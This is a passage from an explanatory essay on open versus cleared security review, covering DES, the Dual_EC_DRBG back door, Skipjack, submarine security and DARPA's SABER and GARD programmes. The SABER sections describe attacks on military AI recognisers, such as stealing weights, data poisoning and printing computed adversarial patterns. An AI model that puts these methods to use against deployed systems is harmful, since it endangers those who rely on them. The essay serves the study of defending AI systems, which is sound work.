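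The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) is more favorable to secrecy. IBM designed this cipher in the early 1970s, the NSA reviewed it, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The government published the algorithm but did not explain the design of its S-boxes, eight tables that replace one group of bits with another. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

In 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits, and counts how often each difference appears between the two encrypted messages. If some differences turn up more often than they would by chance, the attacker can use them to work out bits of the key. The technique worked well against several other ciphers but was impractical against DES, because it needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion)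 chosen messages.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its Strength Against Attacks* (1994). IBM knew of the technique by 1974 and designed the S-boxes to resist it. After talking to the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers and reduced the American lead in the field.

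Academics therefore took about 16 years to rediscover what IBM and the NSA already knew. An army that had published an ordinary cipher in 1975 and waited for outside criticism would have had no warning of this attack until 1990. Meanwhile, the NSA could have used the attack to read the army's messages.

But the closed experts had protected DES less well against linear cryptanalysis, a different technique that the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It needed only about 2⁴³ messages. The S-boxes were not especially resistant to it, so the designers had either missed it or thought it unimportant.

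Outsiders were also right about the length of the DES key. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that 56 bits was too short because a government could build a $20 million machine to try every key in about a day. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency had wanted an even shorter key of 48 bits. The NSA helped keep the key short, although it also helped make the S-boxes stronger than critics believed. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

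It is hard to know whether the NSA still has such a lead. Far more academics study ciphers now than in 1974. But the security researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than any other American organisation, and outsiders cannot tell what they have achieved since.

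The NSA also still uses classified ciphers for some especially sensitive traffic, although it declassified one, Skipjack, in 1998. It doesn't appear to rely on their staying secret. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, has written that, according to a former official at the NSA's computer security centre, the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. The agency therefore seems to follow Kerckhoffs's principle and treat classification as an extra obstacle.

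This policy is reasonable for an organisation that can assemble its own expert attackers. A small programme office might not be able to assemble them to test a target recogniser, especially if most of the people who know how to fool neural networks work at universities and AI companies.

### Unexplained numbers from the NSA

Review by experts working in secret is useful only if those experts want the system to be secure. The NSA's job also includes reading foreign communications, which gives it a reason to leave weaknesses in place. The clearest example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Programs use such generators to create encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can find the keys.

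The generator relies on two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the bits of the horizontal coordinate of *sQ* and uses the horizontal coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees one block of output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits, and recovers *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

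*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

which reveals the next secret number and all the output that follows.

The NSA had supplied the points without showing how it chose them. Open review found the possible back door fairly quickly. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, described it at a conference in August 2007, about 14 months after NIST published the standard, though they could not prove that anyone knew *d*. NIST acted only six years later, after journalists reported in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

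People other than its builders may also take control of a back door. In 2015, Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had tampered with the code of its firewalls, which used the same generator. Outside researchers found that the intruders had replaced *Q* with their own point, probably so that they would know the matching *d*.

The NSA also supplied the numbers behind a family of elliptic curves that the US government standardised in 2000. Each curve has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, and the NSA derived *b* by scrambling a starting number called a seed. The scrambling was meant to show that nobody had picked *b* directly. But the NSA never explained where the seeds came from. If it knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds.

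In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its unreleased models had found where the curves' seeds came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. This leaves much less room for a deliberate search, so a back door is now far less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result.

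The S-boxes and the seeds were apparently chosen honestly, and the points in Dual_EC_DRBG apparently were not, but in all three cases outsiders saw only unexplained numbers that the NSA had supplied or reviewed. The NSA could have prevented 26 years of suspicion about the curves by explaining the seeds. Explaining IBM's S-boxes, however, would have revealed a valuable attack.

### The lattice results of November 2026

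Open cryptographic review has recently begun to include work by AI models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an unreleased model's results on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems underlie NIST's two main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shown the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of outside cryptographers, who published an assessment on the same day as the results.

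The main result is an attack for quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the computation it requires grows roughly as *n* to a power proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed. As a simplified illustration, if the computation were exactly *n* to the power log₂ *n*, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply it by about 131,000. If the computation instead doubled with each unit of *n*, as it would for an exponential attack, the same change would multiply it by 2²⁵⁶.

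The illustration leaves out enormous constants. CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA with the new attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks that are already impractical. Both standards also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the faster scaling does not apply to them directly. The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon but did not know whether improvements would make the standards easier to break.

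The failed attacks were informative too. Anthropic reported no better attack on any mainstream lattice system using ordinary computers, and its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The panel asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent trying to break them. Such reports would help because, as the banks' PIN processors illustrated, decades without a known attack mean little if few people have tried to find one.

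### The discoveries that stayed secret

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling US officials since the summer that the mathematics behind encryption was advancing much faster than expected. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that officials asked the companies to pause this work, partly because they feared China might steal it.

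The public learned of the disclosures on December 2, when the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and urged the operators of classified and military networks to switch faster to post-quantum encryption. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). It did not name the companies or the algorithms.

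Outsiders started working out the target within hours. The NSA had published guidance on which methods to remove and which could serve as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from those choices that elliptic curves with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Soghoian reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier then heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of the curves built from the NSA's seeds, was broken. Valsorda's list also includes Curve25519, which the NSA did not design. If the inference is right, people who avoided P-256 because they distrusted its seeds gained no protection from this attack.

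Encryption described as "broken" may still protect real traffic. *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (Schneier, 2026), published before the announcement, stressed the large difference between a publishable result and one that breaks real traffic. VandeHei's account fits that distinction, since the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

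On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption used on the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They are withholding their methods.

Cryptographers had studied elliptic curves in public since 1985. If Valsorda is right, about four decades of open review missed the problem, and then two companies reported weaknesses within months of each other. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they had, other well-equipped laboratories could probably find it too, because the curves are public and researchers abroad need no permission to attack them.

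Keeping the method secret still has some value while people replace the curves. Ollie Whitehouse of the National Cyber Security Centre said that about 70% of internet traffic in Britain already has post-quantum protection (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Publishing the method now would expose some of the rest. But an enemy may have recorded encrypted messages years ago, and switching to a new cipher cannot protect those.

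Soghoian objects that the experts who could explain the danger have, as he understands it, promised to keep quiet. Companies have to guess which systems to replace first, and a panicked migration could cause outages and cost much more than a planned one. He also says the NSA may already have known of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use, though there is no public evidence that it did. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

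The secrecy may become more formal. The NSA is considering whether to require clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a first look at any significant findings, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. These would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions.

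Anthropic and OpenAI, while cooperating with the government, cited a warning by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That objection is particularly strong for public ciphers, because clearances would limit who in the United States could look for flaws while foreign researchers could study the same designs. It is weaker for a classified recogniser, because the enemy may not have the design.

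### Why open review worked for ciphers

Publishing AES gave away nothing its users needed to hide. Their secret is a key of 16 to 32 bytes, which they can easily replace. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG did not have this protection, because someone else could hold a secret number that let them predict its output. A recogniser also lacks it, since publishing its weights gives every enemy white-box access.

Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break. NIST asked that breaking even the weakest post-quantum candidates be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key. After Beullens recovered a Rainbow key on a laptop, nobody could argue that the version he attacked met that standard. This agreement also keeps people from overreacting to attacks that aren't practical. In 2011, researchers published an attack on AES that reduced the work of finding a 128-bit key to about 2¹²⁶ steps. It was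 technically a break, but that many steps were clearly still out of reach, so users kept the cipher.

No similar line exists for a recogniser. Suppose a painted roof makes the drone miss a tank in 30% of pictures at noon and 5% at dusk. The developer could call that acceptable and a critic could call it a failure, and neither would be making a mathematical error. Published defences of AI models have also held up less well under open attack than published ciphers have. Outside testers could still help, but the programme would have to decide beforehand which results would require a repair.

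Open review also gave researchers time to break candidates before anyone depended on them. NIST spent nearly five years on AES and almost eight on its first post-quantum standards. Owners of TETRA radios, by contrast, learned of TEA1's weakness after they had bought and deployed the equipment. The NSA warned in December that some of the cryptography built into devices may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It now wants new systems to have spare memory and processing power for future algorithms, which would also make it easier to replace a drone's neural network.

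A military programme could copy the timing more easily than the small key or the agreed definition. It could let outsiders attack a prototype recogniser before any drone carries it, while the developers can still change the network, the camera or the rules of use.

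## What do cleared outside experts find, and what do they miss?

Cleared review lets a programme bring in outside experts without publishing its design. Such reviews are hard to judge because the design and most of the findings usually stay secret. Skipjack, an NSA cipher, is a rare exception. Cleared experts examined it in 1993, and the government declassified it five years later, so anyone could check their conclusions.

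### Skipjack before and after declassification

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed building the Skipjack cipher into chips that would encrypt phone calls and data. The chips would give users strong encryption, but police with legal authority could obtain the keys. Many people suspected that the NSA had also hidden a weakness in the cipher, so the administration promised that respected experts from outside the government would study the secret design and report publicly.

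Five people accepted the invitation: Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the research company BBN, David Maher of AT&T, and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. They met for three days in June and three in July at a research centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that works for the government. They finished their report on July 28, 37 days after the first meeting began.

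According to *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), Skipjack's designer gave the reviewers a complete description of the cipher, the reason for each feature and the history of the design. The critics of DES had never received such an explanation of its S-boxes.

But the reviewers had little time. They wrote that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work, so they concentrated on checking how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. NSA staff told them that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. Some were chosen for their inexperience, so that older approaches wouldn't limit their thinking.

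The reviewers also ran tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA programmers. They checked whether the encrypted output looked random and whether it was correlated with the key or the message. They looked for weak keys and studied the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. The tests could have exposed a crude flaw but probably not a subtle one. For example, they tried the all-zeros and all-ones keys, two of the 2⁸⁰ possible keys.

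They concluded that there was no significant risk of a shortcut attack, meaning one much faster than trying every key, and that this did not depend on keeping the cipher secret.

The reviewers' estimate that Skipjack would be safe for 30 to 40 years was less convincing. Its key is 24 bits longer than that of DES, so trying every key takes 2²⁴ times as much work. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing halves every 18 months. After 24 halvings, in 2029, breaking Skipjack would cost what breaking DES cost in 1993. Their estimate also rested partly on nobody having shown that they could break DES, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine did so in 1998. On the same assumption about costs, an agency with a thousand times the foundation's budget could have searched Skipjack's keys by about 2019 as fast as the foundation searched those of DES.

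The government declassified the Skipjack cipher on June 24, 1998. The next day, five researchers in Israel posted their first results after several hours of work. Skipjack repeats its basic scrambling step for 32 rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full version has. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) described an attack on 16 rounds that was faster than trying every key but far from practical, since it needed about 2⁵⁵ (36,000 trillion) pairs of chosen messages.

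A week later, the same group removed three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* that an ordinary computer could break the altered cipher in seconds using about 500 chosen messages, even though it still had all 32 rounds. They thought this showed that Skipjack lacked a large margin of safety.

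Three of them then extended differential cryptanalysis with a method called impossible differentials. They found differences between messages that can never appear after a certain number of rounds, and ruled out any key that would have produced one. Their attack broke 31 of the 32 rounds slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody is known to have broken all 32. A cryptographer claimed to have done so in 2002, but in 2009 co-wrote a paper acknowledging that no such attack was known.

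The cleared reviewers were therefore right that the full cipher had no usable shortcut, but the 1993 report did not give the cipher's security margin, which the open reviewers correctly found to be thin. A bank choosing a cipher for the next 30 years would have wanted to know both facts.

Skipjack's security margin was thin, but the NSA had clearly avoided some very bad ways of ordering its rounds. The cipher has two types of round and switches between them every eight rounds. When Biham and colleagues switched every four rounds instead, the pattern of differences they were tracking became about two million times more likely. Another order they tried was slightly better than the NSA's.

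The episode gives only limited support for cleared review. The five experts reached the right answer largely by trusting an honest evaluation. They might not have noticed a weakness that the NSA had hidden, especially since NSA staff helped them run the tests. The agency appears to have hidden such a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm in a published standard.

### The flaw outside the cipher

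The part of the system that gave police access was much weaker than Skipjack. Each device had its own permanent key, and two agencies each held half of it. At the start of an encrypted conversation, the device sent a string called the law enforcement access field. It contained the device's identification number and a copy of the conversation's key encrypted with the device's permanent key. The device encrypted the whole field with a key shared by all devices in its family before sending it.

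Police who intercepted a conversation could remove the outer layer and read the identification number. They would then ask the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key, combine them, and use the result to recover the conversation's key.

A user might try to avoid surveillance by replacing the field with nonsense. To prevent this, the receiving device verified a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the conversation's key, and would not decrypt the conversation if the checksum was wrong.

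Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that this check was too short. He had a card containing the secret cipher but did not know how the cipher worked. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 passes. Blaze could submit random strings to his own card until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. If he sent that string in place of the real field, the other person's device would decrypt the conversation normally, but the police would recover a useless key. At the same speed, finding a string that passed a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years.

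Blaze needed only black-box access to a device that anyone could eventually have bought. His result also undermined one reason for classifying the Skipjack cipher. Brickell and colleagues had argued that someone who knew the cipher could build a compatible device without a working access field, but Blaze could get much the same result from an approved device without knowing the cipher.

The cleared reviewers had received a briefing on the access field in June 1993, but they postponed their judgement on the whole system to a final report because other parts were unfinished. They do not appear to have published that report. The public therefore could not learn from their careful review of the cipher whether the police could rely on the system.

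A panel that examined only a target recogniser's neural network could make a similar mistake. It might correctly report that the network resists painted patterns, but an enemy could still defeat the drone by feeding its camera a false picture or exploiting the rules for its use.

### Stealth aircraft and missile submarines

Weapons seldom get a second, public review, as Skipjack did. Most public accounts of cleared teams come from the teams' members or funders, who describe successes more readily than failures.

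For more than 40 years, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre in Massachusetts, has assessed ways to help Air Force aircraft survive attack. It supports the Air Force's Red Team on stealth, which looks for ways an enemy could detect and shoot down aircraft designed to avoid radar. Almost all of the team's findings are secret.

An official publicly mentioned the Red Team's specialists after Serbian forces shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft in 1999 and kept the wreckage. The official guessed that adversaries had already learned something from watching the F-117 for 13 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* quoted General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, as saying the loss didn't worry him. Jumper thought the pieces would not reveal how to manufacture the aircraft or reproduce its overall shape.

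Outsiders cannot tell how much the Red Team's work supported this confidence. The reasoning also applies poorly to a target recogniser, because an enemy who recovers an intact memory chip may not need to reverse-engineer anything.

More is public about the Navy's programme to keep its missile submarines hidden. In the late 1960s, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that there was too little data to estimate reliably how well the submarines could avoid detection. It also warned that the Navy could not sensibly develop countermeasures while the physics was poorly understood, according to *SSBN Security*, Rozmus's insider history of the programme.

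In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, proposed a separate effort on hiding submarines. The Navy already employed people to hunt Soviet submarines with similar technology, but Foster thought that anyone who worked on both hunting and hiding would come to neglect one of them. He wanted separate funding and partly different staff, so that the two groups would compete. The technical work went to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, as Holmboe and Seymour explain in *APL's Submarine Security Program*.

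The laboratory's researchers started from what the laws of physics would allow, rather than from spies' reports of what the Soviets had built. For each possible way of detecting a submarine, such as by sound, magnetism or disturbances in the water, they identified what was uncertain and designed experiments to settle it. They built models and tested them at sea with real submarines. If detection looked feasible, they worked on new equipment or tactics to prevent it. They also returned to old ideas as technology changed.

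According to Rozmus, they found significant potential weaknesses in brief sounds and particular tones the submarines made, in substances left in their wakes, and in how crews raised periscopes and masts. The Navy responded to each with new equipment or tactics. Members of the public could hardly have found these problems, because they could not put instruments on a missile submarine or compare its noise with its patrol records.

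The programme's analysts also concentrated for about 15 years on one way a war could start, a surprise attack in which the submarines would fire all their missiles at once. When another group of contractors studied a long conventional war in 1985 and 1986, it found potentially serious weaknesses in how the Navy planned to operate the submarines, and the Navy then wrote new procedures. These contractors were also cleared, so the improvement came from studying a different kind of war rather than from public scrutiny.

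Rozmus describes a worse omission. The programme had studied what the Soviets could detect in the ocean, but had not adequately considered what they could do with Top Secret information about American operations. John Walker, who spied for the Soviet Union, had spent three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk, Virginia. Cleared experts work inside the system that protects the secrets, so they may forget to ask what happens if it fails.

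Rozmus suggested an approach to submarine patrols that is close to Kerckhoffs's principle. Planners would assume that an enemy receives every patrol order almost immediately, and would redesign operations so that the orders reveal no more than a spy could learn by watching the port.

The submarines seem to have stayed hidden. In an unclassified analysis, Stefanick (2025) still judged them extremely difficult to detect and said a serious attempt to find them would need enormous military spending. But the size of the ocean also helps them, so we can't tell from their survival how much the security programme contributed. Rozmus and Holmboe both worked on the programme and had reasons to think well of it.

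### SABER's attacks on ground vehicles and drones

Knowledge of attacks on military AI is about as patchy today as knowledge of submarine detection was in 1968. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can manipulate AI if they control its input. But they have mostly done so under controlled conditions, and DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown."

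In a typical laboratory study, the attacker has the model's weights and can control every pixel of the input. An enemy who paints a pattern on a tank has neither advantage. A drone may see the pattern at an angle, through glare or in fog, and its camera may process the picture before the neural network receives it, so a pattern that works on a computer might fail in the field. But an enemy can combine methods that academics usually study separately.

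DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in March 2025 to find out which attacks work in practice. Its manager at launch, Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. In a briefing for companies, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) marked eight points where an enemy could interfere, including the scene itself, the sensors, the database of training pictures, the model and the link that carries its results.

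The red team can use four kinds of method:

- physical changes, such as printed patterns, decoys or projected light
- inputs calculated to fool a neural network
- cyberattacks, for example to steal the weights or alter training data
- electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors or communications

The team may use these methods in sequence. For example, it could break into a computer to copy a recogniser's weights, use them to calculate a deceptive pattern, and print the pattern on matte material.

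DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals, requires every attack to work through the AI. Testers may change the model's weights so that a vehicle steers wrongly, but they may not take over the steering directly. This division is reasonable because the Pentagon has an established process for testing ordinary cybersecurity. But an enemy will use whichever method is easier, so somebody has to check for weaknesses that neither kind of test covers.

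SABER also leaves out chatbots and other generative models. It covers smaller networks that classify or interpret sensor data, the kind a target recogniser uses.

The red team consists of contractors and a government team. The contractors develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit. The government team, which may include staff from national laboratories and research centres similar to Lincoln Laboratory, plans the attacks and carries them out with the contractors. The blue team, made up of developers who already work for DARPA or other parts of the government, provides the vehicles and drones.

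DARPA planned a 24-month programme with two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives across country to a destination. The vehicle will probably have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser ranging and radar, so fooling one sensor may not be enough. In the second, the red team tries to make drones fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras.

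Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team begins with existing tools to set a baseline and then brings in new ones. DARPA scores its effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to lie between zero and one. The three *θ* values are the weights given to these factors, and they add up to one. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments.

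A higher score can mean that an attack does more damage or only that it takes less time and money. In an invented example, the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack halves the vehicle's speed, so *P* is 0.5, while *T* and *C* are both 0.4. *R* is then 1 divided by 0.45, or about 2.2. The red team could raise *R* by 40% by cutting the vehicle to about 24% of its normal speed, or by reducing *T* and *C* to about 0.14 each without slowing the vehicle further.

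A cheaper attack is a real danger, so it makes sense to count it. But the score does not measure how many different weaknesses the team found or whether anybody fixed them, so a team could meet its target by refining one good attack.

### What the red team may know

DARPA will vary how much the red team knows, from white-box to hidden-box access, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The earlier call for proposals said the team would receive no passwords, planted back doors or model weights before attacking. Both statements may be true if the team starts with little and receives or steals more in some experiments.

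These comparisons could be the most useful part of SABER for deciding what to classify. Suppose the red team slows the vehicle by 50% when it has the weights, and by 45% when it knows nothing about the model. Hiding the weights would then provide little protection against that team, but it would provide a lot if the second figure were 5%. For a fair comparison, the team would need similar time and money at each level of access, and it could not use what it learned with full access in a later hidden-box test.

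Improving the blue team's defences is outside SABER's scope. DARPA told bidders that it would certainly share feedback with the blue team, but was interested in assessing weaknesses, not in defence. Kitware (2026), a software company that won one of the contracts, later announced that it would develop techniques to protect against attacks, but under DARPA's rules its main job is to help carry them out.

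There is a good reason to have different teams find and fix weaknesses: a team that also has to repair the system might avoid attacks it does not know how to stop. But separation works only if someone else has the time, money and authority to make the repairs. The Navy looked for weaknesses in its submarines for 16 years before it created a programme to develop countermeasures in 1985, although it had already been fixing some of the weaknesses.

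### Who may join, and what has come out

Everyone who attends the SABER exercises needs at least a Secret clearance. DARPA told bidders that American citizens without one would find it difficult to take part fully, although they might do some unclassified research. Permanent residents can also contribute, but not to work that is classified or marked as controlled unclassified information. Universities that use them need a plan to keep them away from the classified work.

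The lead investigator should be a cleared US citizen. Each lead organisation also needs at least three cleared citizens in key management posts, enough cleared technical staff, and facilities for Secret work. DARPA said it would be hard to use a larger, remote crowd because the red team works on site.

Researchers must get DARPA's approval before they publish anything from the programme, so a professor cannot promise a doctoral student that the results will be available for a thesis.

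DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the first contracts to become public came in February 2026, when BAE Systems won $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware announced its two-year, $4 million contract in May. The three contracts total $12.6 million.

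DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises by early December 2026. That may only reflect the schedule. If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercise would end in early 2027 and the drone exercise near the end of that year. But DARPA wanted to test systems that the military might deploy within one to three years of 2025, so some could be in use before SABER finishes.

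### What GARD could publish

DARPA took a more open approach in an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019. GARD's researchers tried to build defences against broad classes of attack and better tests of whether a defence works. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, cited cryptographers as a model, saying they had found that technology improves when people can freely try to break it (DARPA, 2021).

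GARD researchers released a testbed called Armory, where anyone can test a proposed defence against known attacks, and helped expand a public library of attacks and defences. They also released a set of pictures for studying printed patterns that fool object detectors in the real world. Google researchers contributed deliberately broken defences so beginners could practise working out why they fail. Another team, from Intel Labs and Georgia Tech, published its defence code and model weights.

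Researchers often believed that a defence would work against many attacks, then discovered that a slight variation of an attack defeated it. An evaluator who has studied how several defences failed is less likely to accept the next one too easily.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Build and evaluate defences | Attack complete battlefield systems |
| What researchers test | Mostly AI models, on shared data | Vehicles and drones, with their sensors and data links |
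| Funding | Grants were possible, as well as contracts | Contracts and similar agreements |
| Access to the work | Anyone can download many of the tools | The exercises require a Secret clearance |
| Publication | Public tools, data and some weights | Only after DARPA's review |

GARD's tools can help someone test a drone's recogniser, but they don't reveal whether that recogniser works. SABER can do that for the systems it tests. The programmes therefore complement each other more than the contrast between them suggests. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, points readers to GARD's public tools, so cleared evaluators can use work that uncleared people helped to produce.

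DARPA also still supports open research. In June 2026 it published a roadmap called AI Forge, which covers the robustness of AI models to attack. DARPA based the roadmap on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and plans to update it every six months (DARPA, 2026). The roadmap lets officials tell outside researchers which general problems matter without revealing which drone has them.

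### The costs of clearance

The people who learned the most about Skipjack's security margin worked in Israel. The cipher was classified Secret and not releasable to foreign nationals, so they could not have joined the 1993 review, however good they were. SABER's rules similarly exclude many foreign graduate students who work on machine learning at American universities.

A small group can miss things even if each member is excellent. Suppose five cleared experts each have a 10% chance of noticing a weakness, while 50 outsiders with less access each have a 3% chance. If they all work independently, the experts as a group have a 41% chance of finding it, and the outsiders have a 78% chance. The experts' real chance may be lower, because people who trained in the same laboratories and read the same official evaluation tend to overlook the same things. But the outsiders may be no more independent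 if they all download the same attack software.

Better access can reverse that result. A cleared acoustics expert with recordings might find a faint tone in a submarine's noise in an afternoon, while outsiders may have no realistic chance of finding it. Requiring clearance therefore does the least harm when a weakness appears only in secret data or on expensive equipment, and more harm when finding it mainly takes a new idea, such as impossible differentials.

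Clearance can also cause delays. DARPA gave companies 19 days to submit summaries for SABER and 55 days for full proposals. A university with no cleared staff could hardly have qualified in that time, since a lead organisation had to be able to store Secret data before receiving a contract. One prospective bidder warned that approval for a new secure facility could take more than six months.

Reviews by cleared experts can be quick. The Skipjack reviewers finished in just over five weeks, but they did so by relying on the NSA's evaluation and leaving the access field for later. Programmes that need cleared experts quickly are likely to choose people who already do classified work, which makes the review faster but less independent.

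Most cleared experts also depend on the organisation whose work they judge. MIT Lincoln Laboratory works under a main contract with the Air Force on a "no-loss, no-gain basis", according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2026). It has no profit at stake, but its staff still rely on the Air Force for work. David Maher, one of the Skipjack reviewers, was helping AT&T use the encryption chip in a telephone security device during the review. There is no sign that this changed his judgement, but a critic could reasonably have asked for a reviewer whose employer was not planning to sell the chip.

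SABER has a similar problem, because DARPA pays for the red team and funds at least some of the systems the team attacks. One bidder assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for off-road driving, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. In January 2026 DARPA declared RACER ready for use by military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). If RACER is the target, a very successful red team would embarrass its own sponsor. Foster's arrangement for the submarines offers a partial remedy, since he gave the people looking for weaknesses their own budget, with oversight from the Defense Science Board.

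The hardest drawback to reduce is that other experts can't check the findings. Readers of the 1993 report had to trust five people until the government released the cipher. When cleared scientists reviewed missile-defence software in the late 1990s, their critics had no such release to settle the argument. DARPA plans to pass SABER's methods to the Pentagon's testing office, Cyber Command and others, so its results can reach other cleared testers. But if DARPA announced only that a drone had passed, an ally thinking of buying the drone would not know which attacks the red team had tried, how long the team had worked, or whether it had seen the model's weights.

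## What have Defense Department bug bounties tested?

The Defense Department publishes more about its bug bounties than about its cleared red teams, and far more people can take part in the bounties. Since 2016, thousands of outsiders, including a teenager and foreign researchers who could not have joined SABER's exercises, have looked for flaws in the department's computers. But the department has mostly had them test public websites rather than weapons.

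### From invitation to payment

A bounty begins with a scope, which lists the systems that testers may attack and the methods they may use. For example, organisers might let testers break into a recruiting website but forbid them to overload it with traffic or copy applicants' records. The permission usually has an end date. The Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon unit that ran the bounties, describes each one on its *Hack the Pentagon* web page as a "time-boxed assessment".

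An open bounty admits almost anyone who registers and passes a basic check, while a private bounty admits only invited researchers, who may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Testers also need written authorisation, because breaking into a government computer without permission is a crime. The authorisation makes the break-in lawful as long as the tester stays within its scope.

The organisers triage each report by trying to reproduce the flaw, judging how serious it is, and checking whether someone else has already reported it. Normally only the first valid report of a flaw earns money, and more serious flaws earn more. The organisers then pass the flaw to whoever can repair it.

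These rules affect what testers find. Testers who are paid only for being first have a reason to look for flaws that are quick to demonstrate. If they must stop at the edge of one website, they can't show how an enemy would move from there into a more important network.

### Hack the Pentagon

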